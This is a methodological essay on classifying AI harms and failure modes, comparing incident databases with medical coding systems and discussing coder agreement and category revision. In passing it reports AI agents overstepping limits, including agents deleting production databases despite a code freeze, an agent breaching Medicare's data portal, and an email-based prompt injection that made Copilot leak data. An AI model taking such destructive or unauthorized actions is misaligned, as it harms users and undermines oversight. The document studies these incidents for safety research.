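The teenager's death is also easy to classify, but the attachment to the chatbot during the ten months before it is harder. AIAAIC lists several psychological harms that fit, including addiction and over-reliance. CSET's second edition has no category for psychological harm, so its coders could mention the attachment only in the notes, unless they judged the chatbot's messages to be detrimental content.

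Suppose another teenager became just as attached and isolated but recovered after getting help. AIAAIC's coders could record the same psychological harms as before, while CSET's might record no harm. This gap in CSET's categories is easy to overlook when the teenager dies, because coders can record the death instead.

### Is dependency a harm or a failure?

These cases are new mostly in their failure modes, since people lost data and took their own lives long before AI agents and chatbots existed. The chatbot case is less clear-cut because researchers disagree about whether dependency is a harm or a failure. AIAAIC lists over-reliance as a harm, while Wang and colleagues count unhealthy dependency as a failure in the interaction between a person and a system. Jiao and colleagues have a harm type for dependency and also a failure mode called "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design",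 which they chose for the Character.AI case.

Anyone who compared "overreliance" counts from these taxonomies would be comparing harms with causes. Using both harm codes and failure codes is reasonable if their definitions don't overlap. In this case, the harm code could cover the boy's dependence on the app and his withdrawal from other people, and the failure code could cover the product's part in them. Jiao and colleagues mention two contributing failures: the app offered emotionally intimate characters to a minor, and it did not direct users to help when they showed signs of self-harm.

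### Revising the categories for generative AI

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They started with a list of harms drawn from two taxonomies, AIAAIC's and one by Weidinger and colleagues, and revised it as they coded.

Li and colleagues found only one harm that earlier lists lacked, which they called "overburdening ecosystems". It covers AI-generated material that overwhelms a place meant for human work. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submission pages. They applied the code to 26 incidents. They also heavily revised a few existing harms and expanded privacy from a single harm into a category of several. The final list has 41 harms in 12 categories.

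The list of failure modes needed more work. Li and colleagues started with a taxonomy of engineering failures by Raji and colleagues, but in many incidents the system worked as designed and a person used it badly. They added a group of use-related failures, which covered 301 of the 499 incidents, including 198 cases of malicious use.

This supports the idea that new incidents fit existing harm categories better than existing failure-mode categories, but the comparison isn't quite fair. AIAAIC's volunteers wrote their harm definitions while coding incidents from one of the two databases that Li and colleagues used, so those definitions were likely to fit. Raji and colleagues did not set out to cover misuse.

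Li and colleagues also split "implementation failures" into three categories. Hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact, applied to 56 incidents, and failure to comply with contextual norms applied to 36. Failure of commonsense reasoning applied to only two, which is too few to tell whether coders can use the category consistently.

When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst plausible outcome. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether this was the wrong decision, so the coders assumed it was. The rule gives every incident a harm code, but it mixes harms that happened with harms the coders assumed. Two people coded the incidents separately and settled their differences by discussion, but Li and colleagues give no agreement figure in their methods, so it is hard to know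 how often the two coders made the same assumption.

Li and colleagues also warn that both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly are unlikely to appear. They used the codes for addiction and over-reliance only once each. The Character.AI case may have reached the databases only because it ended in a death.

### Which boundaries coders confused

Jiao and colleagues coded 79 of their 1,331 child-related incidents as addiction or compulsive use. That count is a good reason not to delete a code that coders have used only once. It doesn't measure whether such incidents are becoming more common, because they looked only at children and took most of their incidents from the OECD's news monitor.

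They took their broad harm categories from taxonomies that cover people of all ages and made few changes to them. During pilot coding, they found cases that the narrower harm types couldn't describe without losing something important, so they added types for sexualization, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and dependency. Some existing types were unnecessary. Coders never used "anxiety / distress", perhaps because "emotional distress" was also on the list and covered 36 incidents.

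For 112 incidents, or 8.4 percent, the reports didn't support any category of harm to an individual child. Jiao and colleagues left the field empty but kept these incidents in their other counts. In the ICD's terms, these are "unspecified" cases, so better reports, rather than a new category, would help classify them.

Jiao and colleagues added a worst-case flag to incidents where it was unclear whether harm had fully occurred. This is better than building a worst-case assumption into the harm code, because analysts can exclude the flagged incidents. But the two coders reached a kappa of only 0.58 on the flags, so which incidents get excluded depends partly on who coded them.

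Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Jiao and colleagues report that coders had the most trouble distinguishing violations of contextual norms from noncompliance with rules or regulations, and improper use from malicious use. The second distinction depends on the user's intent, which may not be clear from a news report.

The confusion over norms and rules matters most because the two codes together cover 625 incidents, or 47 percent of the collection. For example, Snapchat's chatbot My AI discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues call this mainly a violation of contextual norms. A coder who believed it also broke a child-protection law could call it noncompliance, so the choice may depend on how much law the coder knows. Merging the codes would end the disagreement but hide whether a rule already existed, which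 a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to write a new rule or enforce an old one.

This code's name could mislead anyone comparing studies, because two studies use similar names for different failures. Li and colleagues use "failure to comply with contextual norms" for systems that don't do what users expect, such as a chatbot that produces gibberish. Jiao and colleagues use "violation of contextual norms" for systems that break expectations about safety, age or consent in the settings where people deploy them. The codes cover 7 percent of incidents in the first study and 30 percent in the second. Someone who matched them by name could wrongly conclude that the same failure was four times as common among children.

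### Twelve failure modes for agents

Wang and colleagues built a taxonomy for failures between people and agents. They searched the 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database by product name, tag and title, then removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, leaving 695 incidents. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include voice assistants and chatbots, and in 65 percent of the incidents the user was involved in every action the system took.

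Two researchers described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions into failure modes. Over more than sixteen rounds, the team revised the definitions and the two researchers recoded the same incidents. They split a mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. For example, "no timely intervention" means the user had no real chance to stop the action, while "intervention or handoff failure" means the user tried but it didn't work.

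Wang and colleagues merged failure modes that described the same breakdown from different perspectives. In some incidents users couldn't tell what an agent was able to access, and in others the agent did more than they had asked. They put both under "boundary violation" because in both the agent went beyond what users thought they had delegated.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
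| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 0.93 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 0.92 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 0.85 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 0.85 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 0.89 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 0.80 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 0.91 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 0.91 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 0.79 |
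| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | 56 | 0.74 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 0.89 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 0.81 |

An incident can have several failure modes. Wang and colleagues use the Replit case as an example of insufficient control, because the limit the founder had set didn't hold. Their example of no timely intervention is a 2026 incident in which a coding agent in the software tool Cursor deleted the production database and backups of a company, PocketOS, in about nine seconds. A harm taxonomy would probably give both cases the same code, but the remedies differ. Replit's customer needed a freeze that the agent couldn't override, and PocketOS needed a pause before the deletion took effect.

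The kappas come from 139 incidents that the two researchers coded independently, and they are much higher than the agreement on failure modes among children's incidents. This may be partly because the researchers decided yes or no on each mode separately, while Jiao and colleagues' coders had to choose one mode from a long list. The two researchers had also spent sixteen rounds writing the definitions together. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 139 incidents separate from the 200 used to write the definitions. If they drew the 139 at random from the whole collection, the researchers would already have seen about 40 of them. As with AIAAIC's volunteers, people outside the team might agree less often.

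The figures for rare modes are also imprecise. "Intervention or handoff failure" applies to 6 percent of the collection, so a sample of 139 would contain eight or nine cases. If two coders each find nine cases, kappa is 0.88 when they agree on eight of them and 0.76 when they agree on seven.

All 12 modes occurred both when users were closely involved and when the agent worked largely on its own. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy changes the form a failure takes but doesn't require a new set of categories. They admit that this partly reflects their method, since most agents in the collection they used to develop the modes had little autonomy. A team that started with highly autonomous agents might have divided the failures differently.

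### What a saturation check can show

A taxonomy is saturated when further cases no longer require new categories. To test whether theirs was saturated, Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records their search had not picked out. They found 23 that belonged in the study, and all 23 fitted existing failure modes. They concluded that the taxonomy was saturated even though the search had missed some incidents.

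The check was useful because a search for words such as "agent" could easily miss unfamiliar kinds of incidents. It also gives an estimate of how many the search missed. If 8.2 percent of the unselected records belonged in the study, the search missed about 230 incidents, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 150 to 330. The 695 incidents would then be about three quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

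The evidence for saturation is weaker because it depends on only the 23 relevant incidents, not all 280 records. If 12 percent of the missed incidents needed a new failure mode, a random sample of 23 would still include none of those about 5 percent of the time. The check can't rule out that as many as one in eight of the missed incidents needs a new failure mode. To lower that limit to 1 percent, researchers would need about 300 relevant incidents without a misfit.

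Fitting an incident into a category also shows little if the category is broad. "Lack of capability or robustness" could cover the Replit case without describing what was new about it. A stricter test would have people who didn't write the definitions code the missed incidents, with "none of these fits well" as an option, and measure their agreement.

Even a perfect result would cover only failures that have already happened and become public. None of Wang and colleagues' incidents involved one agent acting for several parties with conflicting interests, which they think is the case most likely to require a new mode.

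### Labels for missing information

News reports often leave out the facts that a new failure mode depends on. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog of 487 records, each of which needs a source and a quotation that supports it. If the source doesn't establish a fact, the coder must mark it as missing rather than guess.

| Label | What it means | Records |
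|---|---|---|
| Safeguard outcome unknown | The source doesn't say how any safeguard performed | 390 |
| Agency debatable | It is unclear who or what took the decisive action | 113 |
| "Other" trigger | The trigger fits none of the named groups | 113 |
| Out of scope | The security taxonomy that the registry also uses doesn't cover the event | 36 |
| Medium confidence | The record relies on a secondary report | 30 |

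These labels prevent some easy mistakes. For example, 80 percent of the records have no information about safeguards, and an analyst who read that as "no safeguard" would conclude without evidence that most agents had none. Kumar and colleagues leave safeguards out of their statistics for this reason. They had also planned to record what tools each agent could use, but that field is unknown for all 487 records. Even if a fact is important, a field for it can't help classify incidents if coders can never fill it in.

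The 113 "other" triggers deserve a closer look because they make up 23 percent of the registry. Kumar and colleagues keep each trigger's original description, so someone could read these 113 descriptions and see whether a group of similar cases needs its own name.

The registry also separates harm that happened from harm that researchers showed to be possible. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer, so the registry lists this as "demonstrated". It lists the Replit deletion as "realized". Realized harm accounts for 184 records, or 38 percent, so counting every record as a harm would more than double the total.

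Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic, because the second reviewer could see the first person's labels while checking all the records. Instead, they test how much the debatable cases matter. Among the 380 records where they judged that the agent itself had acted, 33 percent involved realized harm. Depending on how they assigned the debatable cases, that share could be as low as 27 percent or as high as 42 percent. This range shows how far one known source of doubt could shift the result, but not how reliable the labels are.

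### Noticing a new category early

Incident databases depend largely on journalists, lawyers and researchers, who may take months to pick up a new kind of harm. People who experience it may write about it online the same day. *Move Fast and Mend Things* uses a language model to look for such accounts in 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected 575,000 posts that seemed to be about harm from AI and extracted short descriptions of the problems. It then merged similar descriptions and, without starting from an existing taxonomy, arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

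The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of MIT's 24 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power, which people seldom post about as a personal experience. The Reddit posts also revealed some harms that the MIT taxonomy doesn't name. One is grief after a company withdraws or changes an AI companion, the subject of about 8,500 posts.

These posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, a model that some users had grown attached to. They jumped again in February 2026, when the company retired GPT-4o for good. This harm would fit poorly into existing categories. AIAAIC's coders could record it as psychological, but it would be hard to place in a failure taxonomy because it came from the model's removal rather than from a malfunction or misuse.

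The researchers say that the effect was visible in their data within days. The posts do show this, but the researchers built the categories afterwards, from the full 18 months of data. To show that the method gives early warning, they would have to run it only on posts up to, say, mid-August 2025 and see whether the category appears. It might not, because the method keeps only the most common descriptions, which makes it more likely to miss a harm that has just emerged.

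The labels are also rough. In a check of 50 posts that the model had selected, about 70 percent concerned AI harm, so well over 100,000 of the 575,000 posts may not. The two researchers who checked the model's category labels on 60 posts agreed 71.7 percent of the time (AC1 0.645), but with a kappa of only 0.31.

This level of agreement is too low to measure small changes in a category, but it may be high enough to notice a sudden jump. If the model mislabels posts at a fairly steady rate, its errors affect the size of a category more than the timing of a spike. A spike can't confirm that the harm is real or show how many people it affects, especially as Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American. But maintainers can use it to decide where to look for cases they can document. For example, posts about agents that took drastic actions without permission rose steeply in early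 2026, and one user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory, the same kind of failure as in the Replit case.

### The Medicare breach and late disclosure

Early detection is impossible if nobody outside the AI company knows what happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

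By then, most 2026 studies of agent failures had stopped collecting data. Wang and colleagues had copied the two incident databases on June 17, and the Reddit posts ended on June 30. Kumar and colleagues closed their registry on September 5, so they had a few days at most to hear of the breach. If the breach had involved a failure that no existing category covered, probably none of the three studies would have revealed the gap. Wang and colleagues' saturation check couldn't have helped, since it sampled only records that were already public.

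The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A harm taxonomy with a severity scale would capture only the minor effects and might grade the breach as negligible. The prime minister's objection was presumably to how the agent and the company behaved, which only a failure code could record.

Late disclosure also distorts trends. Suppose 40 agent incidents happen every month, and half become public at once and the other half three months later. A chart drawn at the end of June would show 40 incidents for March but only 20 each for April, May and June, so agents would seem to have become twice as safe after March. The AI Incident Database normally dates an incident by when it happened, so this apparent drop would disappear as the remaining cases were added. To compare the months fairly before then, an analyst also needs disclosure dates, so as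 to count only incidents that became public within the same number of days after they happened.

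## A procedure for building, testing and revising a harm taxonomy

Every classification described so far has had to change its categories, and each handles change differently.

| Classification | Who can change a category | How often | Retired categories | Same cases coded under both versions? | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD | WHO and its member states | Revisions about 10 to 30 years apart, plus yearly updates | ICD-11 entries have permanent identifiers | Yes, by national statistical offices | Kappa 0.69 for broad causes of death in Germany |
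| DSM | American Psychiatric Association | Editions up to 19 years apart, plus updates since 2016 | Drop out of the next edition | For generalized anxiety disorder, in the DSM-5 trials | Kappa 0.00 to 0.78, by diagnosis |
| NHS England harm grades | NHS England | One new system, 2021 to 2024 | One combined grade became two | No, though both systems may hold some of the same reports | None known |
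| MedDRA | ICH's maintenance organization | Twice a year | Stay searchable, marked "non-current" | Software regroups old reports instead | 88 percent, not corrected for chance, in one study |
| CSET | CSET's researchers | One new edition, in 2023 | Psychological harm and severity disappeared | None known | None known |
| AIAAIC | A volunteer working group | At least version 1.7 by September 2025 | Old labels remain in early data | None known | Measured but not published |
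| MIT tracker | MIT's researchers | One new subdomain in 2025 | Two subdomains have swapped numbers between publications | Planned, by recoding every incident | Weighted kappa 0.31 for severity, on ten incidents |

A procedure for AI harms has to borrow from several medical classifications, because none does everything well. MedDRA's maintainers are good at keeping old reports comparable, but researchers have hardly tested whether its coders agree. The DSM-5 trials produced careful agreement figures, while the American statisticians who compared ICD-9 with ICD-10 measured how counts changed, not whether coders agreed.

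### What medicine has and AI databases lack

Medical coders often have long training, but many people who code AI incidents are volunteers or researchers on short projects. An AI harm codebook therefore has to be clear enough for someone to apply it from its text alone.

Medicine's subject matter is also more stable than AI's. Doctors still see heart attacks and broken legs, as they did in 1990, but AI agents were not in wide use when most AI harm taxonomies appeared. Medical records are usually fuller too, although death certificates can be vague. The record of an AI incident may rest on a single news story, and important facts may come out in court years later. Maintainers should keep the original reports so that they can recode incidents when new facts emerge.

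Finally, nobody has the kind of authority over AI harm categories that WHO and ICH have over their code sets. Even WHO can't make countries switch versions at the same time. According to *ICD-11 and diabetes*, Brazil aims to use ICD-11 nationwide by 2027, and Japan plans to use it to code deaths the same year, while Australia's target is 2031. The maintainers of an AI database can at least control its codes and attach a version number to every record.

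### Nine steps and the evidence for them

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Record harm, failure mode and technology in separate fields | Inference from ICD-11's three-part codes |
| 2. Write rules for what each category includes and excludes | Tested on political texts |
| 3. Run a pilot with coders from outside the team | Tested on political texts and, on a very small scale, on AI incidents |
| 4. Report agreement for each category, with intervals | Done in the DSM-5 trials, and justified by simple arithmetic |
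| 5. Decide in advance what each result will trigger | Inference from a medical protocol that has no results yet |
| 6. Watch the residual categories | Inference from the ICD, plus one tested repair on political texts |
| 7. Release versions on a schedule, with a fast route for urgent additions | Long practice with MedDRA |
| 8. Never reuse a code | Long practice with MedDRA |
| 9. At each change, code the same incidents under both versions | Tested on 1.85 million deaths, but inference for AI incidents |

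We can tell from long practice that a step is workable, but not how much worse MedDRA would be without it. None of the AI databases in the first table appears to have carried out all nine steps.

### Separate fields and written rules

In the Baltimore case, the harm field would hold the student's detention, the failure field would hold the misread object and the missing human check, and the technology field would hold the weapons detector. If another school's door-entry software locks a student in a room, the incident can get the same harm code even though the technology is new.

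Each field should allow several codes, with one marked as primary for yearly totals, as in MedDRA. The MIT AI Incident Tracker team suggests instead having a model score how relevant each of the seven domains is to an incident. Scores would preserve more information, but anyone who wants a count must choose a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 would change the totals just as a new definition would, so the cutoff needs a version number too.

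A usable codebook entry for privacy might read, "Someone collected, exposed or used a person's real information without permission. Include covert monitoring at work. Exclude fake images of a person, which belong under likeness." The exclusion matters most, because coders can use it to find the right category for an excluded incident.

Rules like these can greatly improve agreement between coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded 100 political texts for whether each concerned an adversary's domestic politics. With a short codebook, alpha among the three was about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. When they recoded the texts, alpha rose to 0.64.

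The three coders had written the new rules and had seen the texts before, which probably helped them agree. But several language models given only the written instructions also agreed with the humans much more than before, reaching an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64, so the codebook's text must account for a good part of the gain. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions, so a maintainer who relies on a small model should check that it can follow a detailed codebook.

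### A pilot with coders from outside

A team that has discussed its categories for months can't tell how well the written rules work alone. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for deciding whether politicians claim credit, share it or shift blame after European summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The two groups may also have differed in skill, but a gap this large suggests the original team relied on conventions it had never written down.

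*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) tested its taxonomy of failures in AI evaluation with a suitable outsider, an engineer at Meta. The engineer received six definitions and 20 incident descriptions, with no examples or discussion, and chose the same category as the author for every incident (kappa = 1.00). However, coders who disagree on 14 percent of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 in about 5 percent of such tests. The engineer was also an expert in the subject, so the result doesn't show how well a journalist or volunteer would apply the definitions.

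After the pilot, the team has to find out why coders disagreed. Tai and Li, who compared a language model's codes with existing human ones, sort each disagreement into one of four groups:

- The model broke a clear rule.
- The human code was wrong or inconsistent.
- The rule was unclear or contradicted another rule.
- Settling the case would require a new decision about what the category means.

Tai and Li rewrite a rule only for the third reason, and only if most of the five to ten texts they review show the same problem with its wording. In a collection of reports on political violence in Pakistan, a model often missed government attacks on civilians. Tai and Li did not change the definition of such attacks, because human coders had given different codes to near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses.

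They also test each rewritten rule on texts that played no part in the rewriting. MIT's pilot lacked this safeguard.

### Why 200 incidents are too few for a rare category

If a category applies to 5 percent of incidents, a random sample of 200 will contain about 200 × 0.05 = 10 cases, though the number will usually vary by chance between 5 and 16. The other 190 incidents mostly show that coders can recognize cases outside the category.

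Suppose that two coders each find ten cases in the sample. The table shows how much depends on the number they have in common.

| Cases that both coders find | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

One more or one fewer shared case changes kappa by about 0.10. With eight shared cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.99, so the coding could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

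An overall agreement figure for the taxonomy hides how few incidents were tested in some categories. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for the causes of failures in AI services, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.00. This is a good result, but it is based on only 31 incidents in four categories, or about eight per category. Jiao and colleagues put 14 of their 1,331 incidents under political and economic harm, eight under intellectual property and six under misinformation. Their reliability sample of 150 would on average have contained 1.6, 0.9 and 0.7 incidents from these categories, respectively, so their alpha of 0.73 provides almost no evidence about the reliability of any of the three.

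To find 50 cases of a category that makes up 5 percent of incidents, maintainers need to review about 1,000 random incidents. They can review fewer if they draw extra incidents from groups likely to contain cases, as the DSM-5 researchers did with patients. They must also test a random sample of the incidents they passed over in their first search, or they will measure agreement only on obvious cases.

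If even this yields too few cases, the maintainers can publish the raw cell counts and say they don't know how reliable the category is. They could still list its incidents for readers who want examples.

### Deciding in advance what a result triggers

An agreement figure is more useful if the team has already decided how to respond to it. Tegegne, Tu and colleagues (2026) published such a plan in *Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain* before starting work. They will match 307 terms for automatic emergency alerts, such as "fall" and "transport accident", to entries in ICD-11. Two coders will work independently, and an expert in WHO's classifications will check a pilot. The table shows the project's thresholds for alpha, with suggestions for adapting each one to an AI database.

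| Alpha | Action in the protocol | Possible action for a harm category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | Accept the results | Publish yearly counts |
| 0.67 to 0.80 | Interpret the results with caution | Publish counts, but draw no conclusions from small changes |
| Below 0.67 | Re-examine the rules and retrain the coders | Rewrite the rule, test it on new incidents and meanwhile publish only a broader category |
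| 0 or below | Also recode everything | Withdraw the old counts until coders have redone them |

Setting thresholds early prevents a team from lowering its standards after a disappointing result. It would also have avoided some of the dispute over DSM-5, whose leaders argued about acceptable kappas after the trials were over.

One weakness of the protocol is that an alpha of 0 triggers full recoding but an alpha of 0.01 doesn't, although the two are practically the same. The thresholds also apply to overall agreement, so a few unreliable categories could go unnoticed among many reliable ones. For a harm taxonomy, it would be better to apply the thresholds to each category and add a rule for wide intervals. If an interval runs from 0.59 to 0.99, for example, it makes sense to code more cases before rewriting anything.

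Tegegne and colleagues have no results yet, so their protocol shows how to write such a plan but not whether it improves the coding.

### Repairing and watching the residual categories

A badly written definition of "other" can cause errors in the remaining categories. In the Pakistani collection, "other" was originally defined as incidents that were "not easily categorized". When Tai and Li gave the codebook to a model, it found only 42 percent of the incidents that humans had coded as "other" and put many of the rest under assassination.

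Tai and Li replaced the vague wording with two conditions. An incident is "other" if the report has too little information about the attacker and the target, or if the event fits none of the named categories. They also limited assassination to cases where the report indicates that someone had singled out the victim. On new texts, the model's F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or includes wrong ones. The score for riots rose from 0.73 to 0.77, although they had not changed that definition.

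The higher scores show that the model's codes matched the existing human codes more closely, but those human codes may contain mistakes. The new definition also combines two conditions that the ICD separates as "unspecified" and "other specified". An AI taxonomy should give each condition its own code.

Someone should read the new cases in "other", perhaps every three months, and look for several that resemble each other. Tracking the category's size isn't enough, because even an increase from 20 to 32 of 400 incidents in a year could be chance. The reviewer should also read a sample from the broadest named categories, where a new kind of failure can go unnoticed, as the Replit case would.

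### Scheduled releases and a fast route

A yearly release that takes effect on January 1 would suit most AI incident databases, because each year's incidents would then fall under a single version. MedDRA changes twice a year, but it has paid staff and software that regroups old reports. A small team releasing that often would spend much of its time on double coding.

Urgent additions need a faster route, like the special MedDRA update for COVID-19. This route should only add categories. Moving or redefining existing ones can wait for the next regular release, when the team has time to measure the effect.

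A category added in a hurry also needs a counting rule and a later review, because the cases may change. In Harteloh's Dutch data, among death certificates that mentioned COVID-19, doctors listed it only as a contributing condition on 4.7 percent in 2020 and 16.4 percent in 2022. A counting rule written for the first months of a new AI harm could likewise fit later cases badly.

When a team retires a category, it should keep the code in the database, mark it as retired and link it to whatever replaced it. Tegegne and colleagues use labels that would work for these links. An old category can be equivalent to a new one, broader, narrower or merely related, or it can have no match. In their project, the alert term "fall" is broader than the ICD-11 entry "unintentional fall", because a fall can also be deliberate. An analyst can tell from such a label that the two counts should not be treated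 as one series.

### A worked revision

Suppose a database's old privacy category covered any misuse of information about a person, including fake images. The new version uses the narrower definition given earlier. Coders classify the same 400 incidents under both versions. Fifteen incidents with fake images leave the privacy category, and three cases of covert monitoring at work move into it from the autonomy category.

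| | New version: privacy | New version: not privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version: privacy** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Old version: not privacy** | 3 | 337 | 340 |
| **Total** | 48 | 352 | 400 |

The comparability ratio is 48 / 60 = 0.80. Last year the database recorded 100 privacy incidents under the old version, and this year it recorded 90 under the new one. Under the new definition, last year's count would have been about 100 × 0.80 = 80, so the count has risen by about 12.5 percent. Comparing the unadjusted counts would show a 10 percent fall.

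The ratio is estimated from a sample, and its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.69 to 0.93, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 4 percent to a rise of 31 percent. Double coding 400 incidents is enough to cast serious doubt on the apparent fall but not to establish a rise. With 1,600 incidents and the same proportions, the range would narrow to a rise of 4 to 22 percent. If the database is small, its maintainers could avoid this uncertainty by recoding all of last year's incidents.

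The coders should also check that the new definition caused the moves. With ordinary disagreement, about as many incidents would move into the category as out of it, so 15 moves out and three in suggest that the new wording is responsible, while ten out and eight in would not. It helps if the same people code with both versions and write down a reason for each move.

The old and new privacy categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Under the rule that a code's meaning never changes, the new category needs a new code, even though its name is the same.

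Early ratios are worth publishing even if they later change. For the switch to ICD-10, waiting for the final ratios would have made little difference. Anderson and colleagues gave a preliminary ratio of 0.6982 for influenza and pneumonia. The final ratio is 0.6974, according to *Comparability ratio*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) updated in September 2026. For Alzheimer's disease, the ratio rose from 1.5536 to 1.5812.

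Even a correct adjustment removes only the effect of the new definition. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw incident counts depend on how often people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. If privacy incidents rose by 12.5 percent while use rose by 50 percent, incidents per use would have fallen by a quarter.

### When coders disagree about values

Some researchers would object that a procedure for raising agreement treats every disagreement as a mistake. Two coders may fully understand the Baltimore case and still disagree about whether a brief wrongful detention violates someone's rights, and forcing them to agree would hide that difference of opinion.

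Nakamura and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared 13 language models with three human coders on texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where humans agreed best, the models matched one human's code about 89 percent of the time when the other two humans agreed, and 66 percent when they didn't. The same texts are evidently hard for both humans and models, so much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the rules rather than careless coding.

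A text can be hard to code for reasons unrelated to values. On the one task where Nakamura and colleagues tried clearer rules, much of the disagreement disappeared. It makes sense to repair the rules first and then check whether the remaining disagreement follows a pattern. If lawyers consistently see a rights violation where engineers don't, the difference probably comes from their values or training, which wouldn't explain why one person's answer changes from week to week.

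Maintainers can then show the disagreement by reporting a range, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest. Suppose that 12 of this year's 90 privacy incidents could reasonably belong in other categories, and eight incidents from other categories could reasonably count as privacy incidents. The count is then between 78 and 98. Last year's adjusted figure was 80, so whether privacy incidents rose or fell depends on the disputed cases.

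To find disputed cases without having people code every incident, Nakamura and colleagues have several models code them all and look for incidents on which the models disagree. People then judge a random sample to correct for disputes the models missed. When in doubt, they should mark a case as disputed, because missing a dispute makes the range too narrow. If coders dispute a large share of incidents, the range will be too wide to show a trend, so it is useful to check that share before drawing a chart.

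### When models can recode everything

Recoding a whole archive is itself double coding, provided that the maintainer keeps the old codes. Language models can now do this quickly, so a maintainer might see no need to double-code a separate sample, mostly because recoding everything now takes so little work.

The new codes also need checking, because a model can be accurate and still produce a false trend. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95 percent accuracy can seriously distort results if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incidents involve privacy in each of two years. In the first year, the model misses ten of them and wrongly adds ten others, so it reports 50. By the second year, journalists have begun to mention "data" in most stories about AI. The model now misses five and wrongly adds 35,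 so it reports 80. The model is 98 percent accurate in the first year and 96 percent accurate in the second, but its counts show privacy harms rising by 60 percent.

Changing models partway through a project adds another risk. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that different models err in different directions, so the change could reverse a finding without the researcher noticing. Revising the codebook can also help one model and hurt another. To correct mistakes by Google's Gemma, Tai and Li revised the category for sharing credit. The revision raised Gemma's F1 score for that category by 0.044 but lowered the score of Meta's Llama by 0.029.

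A maintainer should therefore change the codebook and the model in separate steps, and run the old model with the new codebook in between. That shows how much each change affects the counts. People still have to check some of the codes. In the example above, they would find the 35 wrong codes much faster by reading the second year's privacy incidents than by checking incidents at random.

### When the technology moves on

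Categories that name a technology go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues ask how categories can stay meaningful as technology changes without constant revisions that break comparability. Recording the harm and the technology in separate fields solves part of this problem. Suppose someone grieves after a company withdraws an AI companion. The harm is emotional distress, which existed long before chatbots. Only the technology field needs a new entry, and adding it doesn't change the yearly totals for distress.

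Failure modes fall somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues classified 23 further incidents without adding a mode, but that sample is too small to show that their list will last. A database's maintainers could review its failure modes every year and its broad harm categories about every five years, or sooner if the residual categories show an urgent gap.

The technology field can be a list of tags that editors add to as needed. They don't have to double-code incidents for each new tag, as long as nobody uses the tags to measure trends. A researcher who later wants to know whether incidents with AI agents have become more common can search the original reports from earlier years and apply the tag to those too. Some early reports will contain only a general term such as "bot" or "software", so the count for those years will be a minimum.
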